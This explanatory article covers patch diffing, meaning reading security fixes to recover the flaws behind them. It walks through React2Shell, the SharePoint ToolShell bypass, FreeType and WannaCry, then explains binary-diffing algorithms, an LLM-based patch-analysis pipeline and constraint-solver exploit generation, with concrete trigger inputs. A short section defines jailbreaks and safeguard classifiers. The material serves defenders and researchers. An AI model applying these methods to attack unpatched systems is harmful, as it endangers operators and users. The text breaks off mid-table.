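# Patch diffing and the rapid weaponization of published fixes

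## Patches, exploits and the time between them

Patch diffing is the comparison of versions of a program from before and after a security fix to find the flaw that the fix repairs. Defenders do it to learn what to watch for. Attackers do it because the changed lines usually lead to the faulty code, and from there to the input that triggers the fault, which they can use to attack anyone still running the old version. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but that only some devices have a fix for, though they give no figure. They work at Anthropic, an AI company whose language models now speed up this kind of attack.

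A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that someone can use to do damage. The definition in the CVE Program's *Terminology* covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an attacker can read data, alter it or make the system unavailable. A *patch* is a change that a program's maintainer releases to repair a flaw. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses the flaw to make software do what its owner forbids, such as giving an attacker control of a server. A *proof of concept* often triggers the flaw, typically crashing the program, without giving the attacker control. Xiao and colleagues still count producing one among the hardest steps towards an exploit, because it requires locating the flaw, understanding what triggers it and being able to trigger it on demand. Security professionals use "proof of concept" loosely, and one mentioned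 in a news story is quite often a finished exploit.

Two more terms depend on timing. A *zero-day* is a flaw for which no patch exists when someone attacks it. An *N-day* is a flaw that is publicly known or already has a patch, but remains on systems whose owners have not updated them. The same flaw can be first one and then the other. On 17 October 2026, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, in what became known as the PHP2Shell attacks. PHP's maintainers released patches four days later. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale activity began shortly after that release. The flaw was therefore a zero-day until 21 October, and an N-day after that on servers whose operators had not installed the patches.

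### One flaw from report to attack

A flaw in React went through the whole sequence in about a week. React is an open-source library for building websites, so anyone can read its code. In late 2025, React Server Components, the part of React that runs on the web server instead of in the visitor's browser, contained a mistake in how they decoded incoming data. An attacker without a password could run their own code on a server by sending it one specially built web request. The flaw scored 10.0, the top of the usual severity scale, and was soon nicknamed React2Shell.

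React (2025) published the timeline. On 29 November, the researcher Lachlan Davidson privately reported the flaw to Meta, where React began, through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December there was a fix, and the React team began working with hosting companies and other open-source projects to check it and put temporary defences in place. On 3 December the team published the fix to npm, the registry where JavaScript developers download packages, and announced the flaw publicly.

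Those four days of silence worked as an *embargo*, an agreement to keep a flaw and its fix secret until a set date. Embargoes give people time to write, test and distribute a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Their length varies a good deal. For serious flaws in Linux, Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, asks that the organisations that package Linux for users get about a week's notice, and never more than 14 days.

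React's announcement was an *advisory*, a public notice in which a maintainer describes a flaw and tells users what to do. It listed the vulnerable versions (19.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0) and the fixed ones, and located the fault in the decoding of data sent to server functions. Operators needed this information to know whether the flaw affected them, but attackers could use it too, and the React team withheld further details until the fix had gone out everywhere. However, fixes to open-source code are public, and a skilled reader can often work out the withheld details from them.

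The advisory also carried a *CVE number*, CVE-2025-55182. The CVE Program runs an international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws and gives each one an identifier, so that a vendor and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisations that assign these numbers should do so whether or not a fix is available. They may also assign a new number to whatever insecurity remains after an *incomplete fix*, a patch that blocks the reported attack but leaves its cause, or a closely related flaw, unfixed. The fix for a related React flaw, which let an attacker freeze a server, soon turned out to be incomplete, so the remaining weakness has its own number.

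Cloudflare, an internet company that filters traffic for many websites, saw scanning and attempted exploitation within hours of the announcement. Its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that 582 million requests matched the company's filters between 3 December and the afternoon of 11 December. That figure overstates the number of attacks, because some of the busiest tools on Cloudflare's list carry the name of Assetnote, a security firm whose scanner looks for unpatched servers. It also includes attempts whether or not they would have worked.

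A working exploit became public a little later. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) dates the first real one to around 30 hours after disclosure. The security company Rapid7 confirmed on 4 December that an exploit shared by another researcher worked. The next morning, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to be using, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, later described one case in which several separate attackers broke into the same victim within a short period (*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, 2026).

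The *time to exploit* is the interval from disclosure or patch release to the first known exploit or attack. In this case, it could be a few hours (to the first attempts), about 30 hours (to the first public exploit that worked) or two days (to the official confirmation of attacks). All three are defensible, and published averages often differ because their compilers chose different endpoints. It is also unclear whether the earliest attackers worked from the code change, the advisory or both.

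### Source code, binaries and what secrecy buys

Anyone could read React's fix because React's code is public. Companies keep the source code of most commercial software private, which might seem to hide their fixes.

Programmers write *source code*, text with names and comments that other programmers can follow. A compiler translates it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that a processor runs, discarding most of the names and structure. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private and ships binaries. Someone looking for a mistake in a single Windows binary faces an enormous number of instructions with nothing to show where to start.

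An update helps an attacker find the flaw it fixes. Microsoft has to deliver the repaired binary because customers' machines have to run it, and anybody can keep a copy of the old one. An attacker can compare the two files, ignore whatever is identical, and use free tools to turn the rest back into something resembling source code. Microsoft also publishes symbols, which match function names to places in the file, and a short advisory giving the type and severity of each flaw. Xiao and colleagues assume an attacker has all of this on the day a Windows patch comes out.

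Dahan (2025), in *Patch Wednesday*, works through the patch for a flaw in NTFS, the system Windows uses to organise files on a disk. Microsoft had disclosed that an attacker could exploit the flaw by tricking someone into opening a specially built virtual disk. In the old binary, Windows read a number from the disk and used it as the position of a table without checking it. In the new binary, Windows ignores the number and calculates the position itself. The difference is only a few lines long, but a reader can learn from it what the mistake was (using the number unchecked) and roughly what triggers it (a disk on which the number is too small).

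Withholding the source code still slows analysts down. They have to guess which file matters, separate the security change from routine ones, and work out how an outsider could reach the faulty code. Dahan estimates that this can take weeks by hand. That delay offered real protection for a long time, but it depended on how few people could do the work, not on anything the vendor had concealed.

### The patch gap

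The *patch gap* is the time between the moment attackers can read a fix and the moment a given system has it installed, so each system has its own gap. For React2Shell, the gap opened everywhere on 3 December 2025 and closed on each server when its operator installed the new version. It may still be open on forgotten servers. Some operators also had to find out that they were affected, because they had never installed React directly and were running Next.js or another framework that includes it.

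With open-source software, a fix can be public before users can install it. Developers usually add the fix to the public copy of their code first and include it in a release later. Xiao and colleagues found a median wait of 19 days for the Firefox patches they examined, and they consider Firefox fast. Linux fixes go through another stage because most people get Linux from a distributor such as Red Hat or Ubuntu, which must pick up the fix and send it to users. The fix for a 2026 Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail was public while some information about the flaw was still private, and Solar Designer complained that the distributors had received no direct warning. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CISA listed that flaw, too, as under attack within days of the researchers' write-up.

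With closed software, the gap normally opens on the day of release, when the patched binary can be downloaded. For most Windows flaws, that is the second Tuesday of the month. The gap closes when a machine has installed the update and, in many cases, restarted, which takes a while even in well-run organisations. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, as a relatively fast example. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

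Operators can have ordinary reasons for patching late. When the PHP patches came out in October 2026, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to confirm that it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Factory controllers and medical devices are harder to patch quickly, because their owners may have promised to keep the equipment running, or may have to wait for a fixed maintenance date or for the manufacturer.

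A fix has to reach every user, but attackers can download it too, and a vendor selling to the public has no way to give it to everyone else first. Many users will then install it late. Vendors can reduce this problem but not remove it. Withholding the patch would keep it from attackers, but it would also leave every customer exposed to anyone who had found the flaw independently.

WannaCry shows how much damage can result when patches are installed late. On 14 March 2017 (Rapid7, 2017), Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. On 12 May, 59 days later, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, struck more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS's IT body had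 sent out alerts in March and April to install the patch. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) cites that body as saying that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched. The attackers didn't need patch diffing, because a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a working exploit online that April. But patch diffing puts the same machines at risk, those with a fix available but not installed.

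### Repairs to AI models

Developers of AI models also make repairs after release, though they often repair a behaviour rather than a line of code. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers respond mainly with *refusal training*, which adjusts the model itself to decline such requests, and *safeguard classifiers*, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs and block some of them.

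Many developers also keep a *model snapshot* available, a fixed version that customers can keep using after a newer one is released. A person with access to two snapshots can send both the same request and compare the answers, as an analyst compares two binaries. But a customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers and never has the file, and a developer who changes a classifier on its own servers doesn't have to wait for anyone to install the change. It is therefore a separate question whether changes to refusal training, classifiers and snapshots reveal useful information to attackers as software patches do. The software case comes first here because its evidence is much older and more complete.

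## How comparing two versions of a program reveals the flaw

A *diff* is a list of the differences between two versions of a file. Diffs of source code are fairly easy to read. One example comes from FreeType, an open-source library that draws text in Chrome and many other programs. Fonts can contain small images, and FreeType calculated the memory each image needed by multiplying the number of rows by the length of a row. If the image was large enough, the result was too big for its variable and wrapped round to a small number, so FreeType copied the image into a space too small for it. A researcher at Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, reported the flaw in November 2014.

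Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, reproduces the fix, a few added lines that reject any image more than 32,767 pixels wide or high, with a comment above them to that effect. Anyone who reads C could find the flaw from those lines in minutes, and would know to put an image over the limit in a malicious font.

The compiled version of the same fix has no comments and few names, so an analyst who has only binaries must first find the change. The analyst gets both versions of the right file, disassembles them, and pairs each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. The analyst then ranks the pairs by how much they differ, reads the ones that look like a repair, and infers what was wrong.

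### Getting two comparable files

On Windows, an update may contain only *deltas*, instructions for turning a base version of a file into a newer one. The analyst applies them to the base version to rebuild the complete file. The advisory usually helps the analyst choose which file to compare. For the NTFS flaw, Microsoft had named the component, so the obvious candidate was the driver ntfs.sys.

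A *disassembler* then turns the machine instructions into readable ones, such as "compare these two numbers" or "jump to this address if the first is larger". It also marks where each *function* begins and ends. A function is a piece of code that does one job and that other parts of the program can call. One file can contain thousands of functions. Flake's *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* reports 2,310 in one version of a Windows XP networking library and 2,321 in the next.

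Comparing the two files instruction by instruction works badly because a small edit to the source can change many of the compiler's arbitrary choices. As Dullien and Rolles describe in *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects*, the compiler may keep a value in a different *register* (one of the processor's few built-in storage slots), reorder instructions, or reverse a test and swap its two outcomes. None of these changes affects what the program does. One early tool that compared instructions marked 3–5% of them as changed between versions. In a program of a million instructions, that leaves at least 30,000 to check by hand to find a fix that may be three lines long.

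### Matching functions by their shape

In 2004, Flake solved this by ignoring most of the instructions and comparing the program's structure. Within a function, a *basic block* is a run of instructions that the processor can enter only at the beginning and leave only at the end. The function's *control flow graph* shows each block as a point and each possible jump between blocks as an arrow. A *call graph* covers the whole program, with functions as the points and calls between them as the arrows.

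Each function then gets a fingerprint of three numbers:

s(f) = (number of blocks, number of links between blocks, number of calls to other functions)

The method pairs function a in the old version with function b in the new one if s(a) = s(b) and no other function in either version has that fingerprint. The three numbers stay the same if the compiler uses different registers or reorders the instructions inside a block.

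Large functions tend to have unusual fingerprints, but a program may contain dozens of small ones with the same three numbers. The method resolves many of these by starting from the pairs it already has. If two functions match, the functions they call probably match too, and there may be only four or five of those to compare instead of two thousand. A fingerprint that is common in the whole program is often unique in a group that small. Each new pair provides another group to search, until no more pairs can be found. On the networking library, Flake's program paired 1,522 functions in about three minutes. The 800 or so left over presumably included both changed functions and ones it couldn't tell apart.

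A year later, Dullien and Rolles extended the search to callers as well as called functions. They also used other clues, such as whether two functions share a name, refer to the same text or both call themselves. Their method accepts the nearest fingerprint if one is clearly nearest, so it can pair a function with its altered version. It then repeats the procedure inside each pair, matching blocks and finally individual instructions.

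One comparison program recognises blocks whose instructions the compiler has only reordered by assigning a small prime number to each type of instruction and multiplying the primes for each block. If "load" is 3, "add" is 5 and "store" is 7, a block containing one of each comes to 105 in any order. A whole number has only one set of prime factors, so two blocks with equal products contain the same number of each type of instruction. The program keeps only the last 64 bits of the product because that is much faster, which leaves a small risk that two different blocks will get the same number.

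### One changed function among six

Suppose an image viewer has six functions, and its maker has just released a patch. The table names the functions for convenience, although an analyst might see only their addresses.

| Function | Functions it calls | Fingerprint, old version | Fingerprint, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Load image, Save settings | (5, 6, 2) | (5, 6, 2) |
| Load image | Read width, Copy pixels | (11, 15, 2) | (11, 15, 2) |
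| Save settings | Write line | (7, 9, 1) | (7, 9, 1) |
| Read width | none | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Write line | none | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Copy pixels | none | (4, 4, 0) | (6, 7, 0) |

Start, Load image and Save settings have unique fingerprints, so the tool matches them immediately. Read width and Write line share the fingerprint (3, 3, 0), so the tool can't yet distinguish them. But Load image calls only one function with that fingerprint, which must be Read width, and Save settings calls the other, Write line. Only Copy pixels is left in each version, and Load image calls it in both, so the two are almost certainly the same function before and after the patch.

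The "copy pixels" function has gained two blocks and three links, as often happens when a programmer adds a check. The compiler splits an existing block at the test and adds another for inputs that fail it. The analyst reads the new instructions and finds that they compare the image's width with 4,096 and leave the function if the width is larger. The old version presumably copied as many pixels as the file specified into a space meant for 4,096, so a file that specifies 5,000 will probably crash it.

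Flake's tables from real patches include Microsoft's 2004 fix to the part of its ISA Server firewall that handles H.323, a standard for voice and video calls. Microsoft had added a range check to the largest of the changed functions, which grew from 22 blocks and 40 links to 26 blocks and 46 links but still made 21 function calls.

### Separating the repair from everything else

The *BinDiff Manual* from zynamics examines a 2008 patch for the Windows file-sharing driver that changed only three functions. Microsoft had disclosed that the flaw involved specially built file names. In one of the three functions, the old code subtracted a length from another number and used the result to decide where in memory to copy data. The new code subtracts with a Windows routine that prevents the result from falling below zero. So an attacker who controlled both numbers could have made the old driver write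 just before the intended area.

Other patches change thousands of functions. Windows updates are cumulative and include ordinary bug fixes and new features, and in May 2025 one of them altered 3,791 functions in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Compilers add to the confusion. They may copy a small function into each of the places that call it, which alters both graphs. A programmer can also rewrite a test without changing its meaning. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, give the example of "i > 10" becoming "i − 1 > 9", which a comparison tool may report as a new check. (A vendor could also create false differences deliberately.)

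One way analysts narrow down the list of changed functions is by name, where the vendor publishes function names. In another 2004 patch, Flake found more than 20 changed functions, but only one had a name connected with PCT, the old encryption protocol that Microsoft had mentioned in its bulletin. The new version made sure that a combined string would not exceed 32 characters. Flake understood the flaw within 30 minutes and had a reliable exploit within ten hours of starting.

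In Windows, *feature flags* can be a stronger clue. Microsoft puts some security fixes behind these switches so that it can go back to the old code if a fix causes trouble. The new file then contains both the vulnerable and the repaired code, with a switch to choose between them. Dahan used one of these flags to confirm which change in ntfs.sys was the repair.

Another approach is to start with the functions that changed least. A security fix is often a single added test, whereas new features and tidying up tend to rewrite whole functions. Brumley and colleagues, who in 2008 built a system for calculating inputs that fail a newly added check, examined where this rule would have ranked the check that fixed the flaw in each of five Microsoft patches. It came first in four patches and third in the other, which changed 21 functions and added five. However, five patches is a small sample, and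 the researchers had chosen flaws that the vendor repaired by adding checks, which favors the rule.

Structural comparison can also miss a repair. If a vendor makes a memory area larger instead of checking what goes into it, only a number changes and the graphs stay the same. Flake acknowledged this limitation in 2004 but thought such patches were very rare. It still applies to the similarity scores in BinDiff, the tool that grew out of Flake's work, because they don't reflect the numbers that instructions operate on.

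### From BinDiff to one-command comparison

In *Plugin focus*, Koret says that Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, probably invented binary diffing. BinDiff was the first publicly available tool for it. It began as a commercial product, but Google made it open source after taking over its developer, zynamics. BinDiff relies on a separate disassembler and works with the three main ones, IDA Pro, Binary Ninja and Ghidra.

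The current version of BinDiff still uses the three-number fingerprint, along with many newer tests. It applies the most reliable tests first, such as whether two functions are identical byte for byte, and uses the weakest, such as the order in which a function makes its calls, only on functions that are still unmatched. Each matched pair gets a similarity score between 0 and 1. Half of the score depends on a summary of the control flow graph, and the rest on the shares of links, blocks and instructions that match. BinDiff then multiplies the score by a confidence value for the tests that produced the pair, so a close match from a weak test ranks low. Analysts sort the pairs by similarity and work through the functions that score just under 1.

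Koret released Diaphora, a free alternative that runs inside IDA Pro, in 2015. It also applies its rules in order from most to least reliable (Quarkslab). Ghidriff followed in 2023 and was presented at the security conference 44CON (Thinkst, *ghidriff*, 2023). Its main purpose is patch diffing (clearbluejar, *Ghidriff*). It runs the whole comparison with a single command and outputs text that people can paste into a blog post. This makes it easier to build into automated systems, including ones that pass the result to a language model.

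None of these tools has solved the problem of compiler optimisations. According to the 2024 paper *SigmaDiff*, these can easily defeat the rules of thumb in tools like BinDiff. Some researchers have therefore trained machine-learning models to match functions that do the same thing even when their graphs look different.

### A language-model system for explaining Windows patches

Finding the changed function is only part of the work, and until recently a person had to do the rest. Dahan, who works at the internet company Akamai, has built PatchDiff-AI, a system that uses language models for most of that remaining work.

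The system divides the task among three *agents*, language-model programs with their own instructions and tools. The first uses a database of Windows files and their purposes to identify the files the advisory probably refers to. The second runs the disassembler and BinDiff and collects the changes. The third picks out the likely repair and writes a report explaining what caused the flaw, how an attacker might trigger it, and whether the patch looks complete. The division saves money because a small model (OpenAI's o4-mini) can describe files, and only the code itself needs the stronger o3. It also keeps irrelevant code out of the model's input, which is limited in length. Dahan found that vague or excessive information made the models' explanations worse.

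Dahan ran the system on three months of patches for one version of Windows 11 and checked a selection of the reports by hand. The reports identified the correct file in 88.6% of cases, the correct function in 83.9%, and the correct cause in 71.4%. Dahan's summary puts the success rate for fully automated reports above 80%, which is true of locating the flaw but not of explaining it. Many of the failures had little to do with the language model, such as when the disassembly software crashed or the system couldn't rebuild a file from its delta. When the model received the right code, it was correct about 96% of the time.

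The reports cost 14 cents each on average, and the one on NTFS took a few minutes, whereas a person would need hours at best. But the reports could be misleading. For a flaw in a Windows logging driver, the system identified the faulty function in about two minutes, and an experienced researcher working with a model then produced a crash within a few hours. Part of that time was lost following a suggestion in one report to alter the header of a log file, which had nothing to do with the real trigger.

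The system failed on the May 2025 kernel update, which changed 3,791 functions. BinDiff paired two unrelated functions, and the model explained the difference between them, though it rated its confidence at only 20%. Another update fixed five flaws in the program that draws Windows' desktop, all of which Microsoft described as improper input validation. The system attributed three of them to largely the same mistake in the same function and produced two conflicting reports on a fourth.

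Both models are from 2025 and far behind current ones, so 71.4% probably understates what the same design could do today. A better model would help less with the kernel update unless it could also redo the matching, and the trouble with the five desktop flaws was mainly that Microsoft had said so little about them.

### What a patch reveals about other flaws

The reports end with an attempt to bypass the patch, and attackers have good reason to try the same. A diff shows which inputs the new check blocks and which it still allows. It also shows what kind of mistake the programmers made, which they may have repeated elsewhere.

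The H.323 patch is an early example. A shared Windows library miscalculated the amount of memory it needed, but Microsoft left the library unchanged and added a check to ISA Server, one of the programs that used it. Anyone who read the patch could see that every program needed such a check before calling the faulty function. Dullien and Rolles searched the rest of Windows and found that the check was also missing from the NetMeeting video-conferencing program and from a component that other applications used for H.323 calls. An attacker could exploit both flaws over a network. The analysis took less than three hours. Microsoft fixed both flaws a few months later. Dullien and Rolles concluded that an incomplete fix can do more harm than good.

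FreeType's 2014 patch left a narrower gap. Images in a font store their width and height as 32-bit numbers, and FreeType cut these down to 16 bits before the new check, so a width of 65,537 became 1 and passed. FreeType then set aside memory for an image one pixel wide and copied in the full-sized one. In October 2020, Project Zero found attackers using this flaw to break into iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. The second fix is nearly the same as the first, but it checks the original numbers, a few lines earlier.

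Stone (2022) describes an even simpler omission in iOS, where Apple checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum. Stone calls a patch *correct* if it stops every way of exploiting the flaw and *comprehensive* if it covers every place where the same mistake occurs, and says that a complete patch must be both. Vendors often block only the route that the reported exploit took, because they are under pressure to release quickly and a patch that stops the proof of concept can look finished. Some patches don't stop even the original proof of concept, such as the one Microsoft released in autumn 2019 for an Internet Explorer flaw that attackers were already using.

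In February 2020, Project Zero's Sergei Glazunov showed how little work it can take to bypass a patch. Glazunov had found attackers using a flaw that Chrome's developers had patched three months earlier, and read the patch. It dealt with loops whose counter could become an invalid number, but it relied on the counter changing by the same amount each time, and a program can change that amount partway through the loop. An attacker could have made the old exploit work again by changing only a couple of lines. Chrome's developers tried a more cautious fix, which introduced a new flaw.

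### The SharePoint patches of July 2025

The same thing happened on a much larger scale with SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In May 2025, competitors at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin demonstrated an attack that combined two flaws, according to Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025). One flaw let an outsider skip the login, and the other let them run their own code on the server. Microsoft patched both on 8 July.

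Kaspersky's *ToolShell* explains what the patches did. SharePoint waived its login check for requests that appeared to come from the sign-out page, presumably so that the page could still load its images and scripts. Attackers could fake that origin. The July patch kept the exception for every page but ToolPane.aspx, which the demonstrated attack had used. It checked whether the requested address ended with that name, and Kaspersky's researchers got past the check by adding one character to the address.

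The other repair was narrower still. SharePoint rebuilt objects from packaged data, and a validator was supposed to reject dangerous types. An attacker could get a dangerous object past the validator by putting it inside a list. Microsoft left the validator unchanged and added code to mark the one component that the attack passed through as unsafe. That code ran only if an administrator started a configuration tool by hand, and Microsoft's guidance for the flaw didn't mention this step. The entire attack still worked on Kaspersky's test server with the July updates installed.

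Someone comparing the old and new files would have learned a great deal from the login patch. It contained the name of the page the attack went through, in a test plainly about the exact spelling of an address, and it left in place the exception that caused the problem.

Greenbone's *ToolShell* records that the German security company Code White had reproduced the original attack by 14 July. The earliest exploitation Sophos could confirm was on 17 July, and Kaspersky saw it become widespread the next day. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* reports that the researcher Soroush Dalili also posted on 18 July that Google's Gemini model had worked out the login bypass with some human help. Microsoft had no patch available when it issued its first public guidance, which is preserved in GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025), so organisations that had promptly installed the July updates were facing a zero-day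 again.

Microsoft released new patches on 20 July for two versions of SharePoint and on 21 July for the third. The patches replaced the test for one forbidden page with a list of the few addresses that may use the sign-out exception, and they repaired the validator. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) acknowledges that the earlier July update had only "partially addressed" the flaws. Kaspersky found that the exploit was almost identical to one for a SharePoint flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2020. The main difference was that the new exploit wrapped the dangerous object in a list, so the second July patch in effect completed the 2020 fix.

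It is less certain whether the attackers found their bypass by comparing files. They had at least nine days between the first patch and the earliest attack Sophos confirmed, which is plenty of time, but they could have learned of the flaws another way.

### How often attackers return to a patched flaw

In 2019, Project Zero began studying zero-days that attackers had used, and its yearly reviews count how many were *variants*, close relatives of flaws that were already public. Variants made up 6 of 24 in 2020 and at least 9 of 18 in the first half of 2022. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) puts the figure for all of 2022 at 17 of 41. Eight of those 17 were variants of flaws that had been used as zero-days in 2020 or 2021, so vendors had known that attackers were exploiting the originals.

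The share rose from 25% to 41%, but Google cautions that this may reflect defenders getting better at spotting variants rather than a change in attackers' behaviour. The category is also fairly broad. The 2022 count includes a flaw in Apple's browser engine that a 2013 patch fixed and a 2016 change reintroduced. One of the six cases from 2020 was a Firefox flaw that Stone doubts anyone exploited. The counts also cover only detected attacks.

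A variant doesn't show that the attacker read the patch. Google attributed four very similar Internet Explorer exploits, used between 2018 and 2020, to the same group. That group understood the weakness and had a working method for exploiting it, so when Microsoft closed one route, the group mostly needed to find another. It could still have learned from the patch which route Microsoft had closed.

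The figures are better evidence that incomplete fixes are common and that attackers benefit from them. Stone thinks more thorough patches, and tests to stop old flaws returning, could have prevented at least half of the zero-days from early 2022. Stone also asks vendors to show a planned fix to the person who reported the flaw. Otherwise that person can only check whether the fix works by diffing the release at the same time as everyone else.

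## Generating an exploit from a patch with a constraint solver

A diff can show an analyst the check that a patch added, but the analyst still has to construct an input that triggers the flaw in the unpatched program. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues automated that step. Their system translated the code leading up to the new check into conditions and passed them to a *constraint solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy every condition. The system produced an input that triggered the flaw for each of the five Microsoft patches they reported on, usually within a few minutes.

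They define the problem in terms of the old program P, the patched program P′ and a *safety policy* φ, a rule that classifies what a program does as safe or unsafe. One policy, for example, might forbid a user's input from overwriting the address to which a function returns when it finishes. The task is to find an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

The second condition ties x to the flaw that the patch repaired, because an input that made both versions misbehave would be triggering a different flaw.

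By this definition, any input that breaks the policy is an exploit, even a proof of concept that only causes a crash. Much of the later argument about the study was over this use of the word "exploit".

The method relies on the fact that programmers usually fix such flaws by adding a check that rejects inputs the program can't handle safely. An input that fails the new check is therefore probably one that the old program mishandles. Brumley and colleagues call it a *candidate exploit*, because the new check may have nothing to do with security. They then run the old program on the candidate to see whether it breaks the policy. This test also weeds out checks that a programmer has merely rewritten.

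### Three inputs out of four billion

The study's main example is a simplified version of a real flaw in a Windows library that Internet Explorer used. The program reads a whole number, "input", and adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd. It stores the result as s, then resizes an area of memory to s bytes.

All the numbers are 32 bits long, so the largest value is 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. Anything larger wraps around to 0 and counts up again. An even input wraps only if it is at least 2³² − 2, and the only even number that large is 2³² − 2. An odd input wraps if it is at least 2³² − 3, which leaves 2³² − 3 and 2³² − 1. So exactly three inputs overflow.

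| Input | Amount added | Resulting s |
|---|---|---|
| 2³² − 3 (odd) | 3 | 0 |
| 2³² − 2 (even) | 2 | 0 |
| 2³² − 1 (odd) | 3 | 2 |

In each case the program allocates either zero or two bytes of memory when it should allocate more than four billion. It will probably crash when it tries to use that memory, and in the real case an attacker could take control of the program.

The patch adds one line before the resizing, which lets the program continue only if s > input. Adding 2 or 3 to a number should make it larger, so the check fails only when the sum has wrapped. Someone guessing at random would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average to hit one of the three inputs. A solver can find one directly from a formula. For the even branch, the formula is

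F(input) = (input mod 2 = 0) ∧ (s = input + 2 mod 2³²) ∧ ¬(s > input)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The first condition sends the program down the even branch, the second describes the calculation there, and the third makes the new check fail. If the addition didn't wrap, s would be larger than the input and the third condition would be false. So the addition must wrap, which requires an even input of at least 2³² − 2. The only answer is 2³² − 2, or 4,294,967,294, which makes s equal to 0.

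An attacker who wants a different exploit can add a condition that excludes the input already found and run the solver again. For the real Internet Explorer flaw, this produced the publicly known exploit and two new ones. Such variants could help evade filters that recognise only known exploits.

### Working backwards from the check

The system derives its formula from the program's instructions. It starts from the target outcome, a failed check, and works backwards, calculating what must be true before each instruction for that outcome to follow. The result at the start of the program is the *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees the outcome.

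In the example, the desired outcome is ¬(s > input). The even branch sets s to input + 2, so before that instruction the condition is ¬(input + 2 mod 2³² > input). The odd branch gives the same condition with 3 in place of 2. At the point where the branches divide, the system combines them:

(input is even ⇒ ¬(input + 2 mod 2³² > input)) ∧ (input is odd ⇒ ¬(input + 3 mod 2³² > input))

The arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". Only the three inputs in the table satisfy the whole formula, so a solver can search both branches at once.

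*Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation* (Brumley, 2011) shows that a machine instruction that adds two numbers also sets six flags, which record such things as whether the result was zero or too large. Where a later instruction jumps may depend on one of these flags. The system therefore translates each instruction into a simpler language that spells out all its effects. The standard backward calculation copies conditions at every branch, so the formula can grow exponentially. The researchers used a version in which the formula grows at most with the square of the number of statements.

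### How much of the program to include

The system must also decide how much code the formula covers. A formula that covers more paths to the new check is more likely to include one an attacker can use, but it takes longer to solve. The researchers tried three approaches.

The *dynamic* approach starts with an ordinary input that reaches the new check and passes it. The system records the instructions that the patched program executes, then uses the solver to look for an input that follows the same path but fails the check. The formula for this single path is small and usually quick to solve. But the program may already have ruled out every dangerous value earlier on that path.

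The *static* approach builds the formula without running the program. The formula covers every path from the place where the program reads its input to the new check, leaving out code that can't lead there. It may be too large to solve. Loops are another problem, because no general method can determine how many times one will repeat. The researchers included a single pass through each loop, so the system could miss a flaw that appears only on a later pass.

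The *combined* approach follows a recorded run partway, then includes every path from that point to the check. It can find a dangerous path that the ordinary input didn't take, without covering the whole program. The researchers usually switched methods at the start of a function.

The choice of where to switch can decide whether the solver finishes. In one Windows networking flaw, a message passed through five functions on its way to the new check. When the researchers included all paths through only the last function, the formula covered 496 paths and the solver took 19 seconds. When they included the last three functions, it covered 10,416 paths with more than 6.5 million expressions, and the solver ran out of memory. They found that formulas generally took either a few minutes or an unreasonable amount of time to solve.

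### The five Microsoft patches

The Internet Explorer flaw was in a routine called DSA_SetItem. A malicious web page could cause an overflow when Windows multiplied the size of an object by the number of objects. Attackers were already using this flaw widely. The flaw in GDI, the part of Windows that draws graphics, was a similar overflow that an attacker could trigger with a picture file. A third memory flaw affected PNG images. If an image contained more transparency values than colours, the extra values overflowed the space set aside for them.

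The other two flaws didn't corrupt memory. Microsoft's ASP.NET filter was supposed to stop visitors to a website from opening folders that might contain passwords or program code, but it recognised only addresses written with forward slashes, so an address with a backslash got past it. The last flaw was in how Windows handled IGMP, a protocol for managing groups of computers that receive the same network traffic. A packet with invalid options sent Windows into an endless loop and froze the machine. The researchers knew of no public exploit for the ASP.NET, IGMP or PNG flaws.

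The table gives times in seconds. The total adds the time for comparing the files to the fastest approach that worked.

| Flaw | Comparing files | Dynamic | Static | Combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA_SetItem | 371.9 | 5.7 | 83.5 | 11.5 | 378 |
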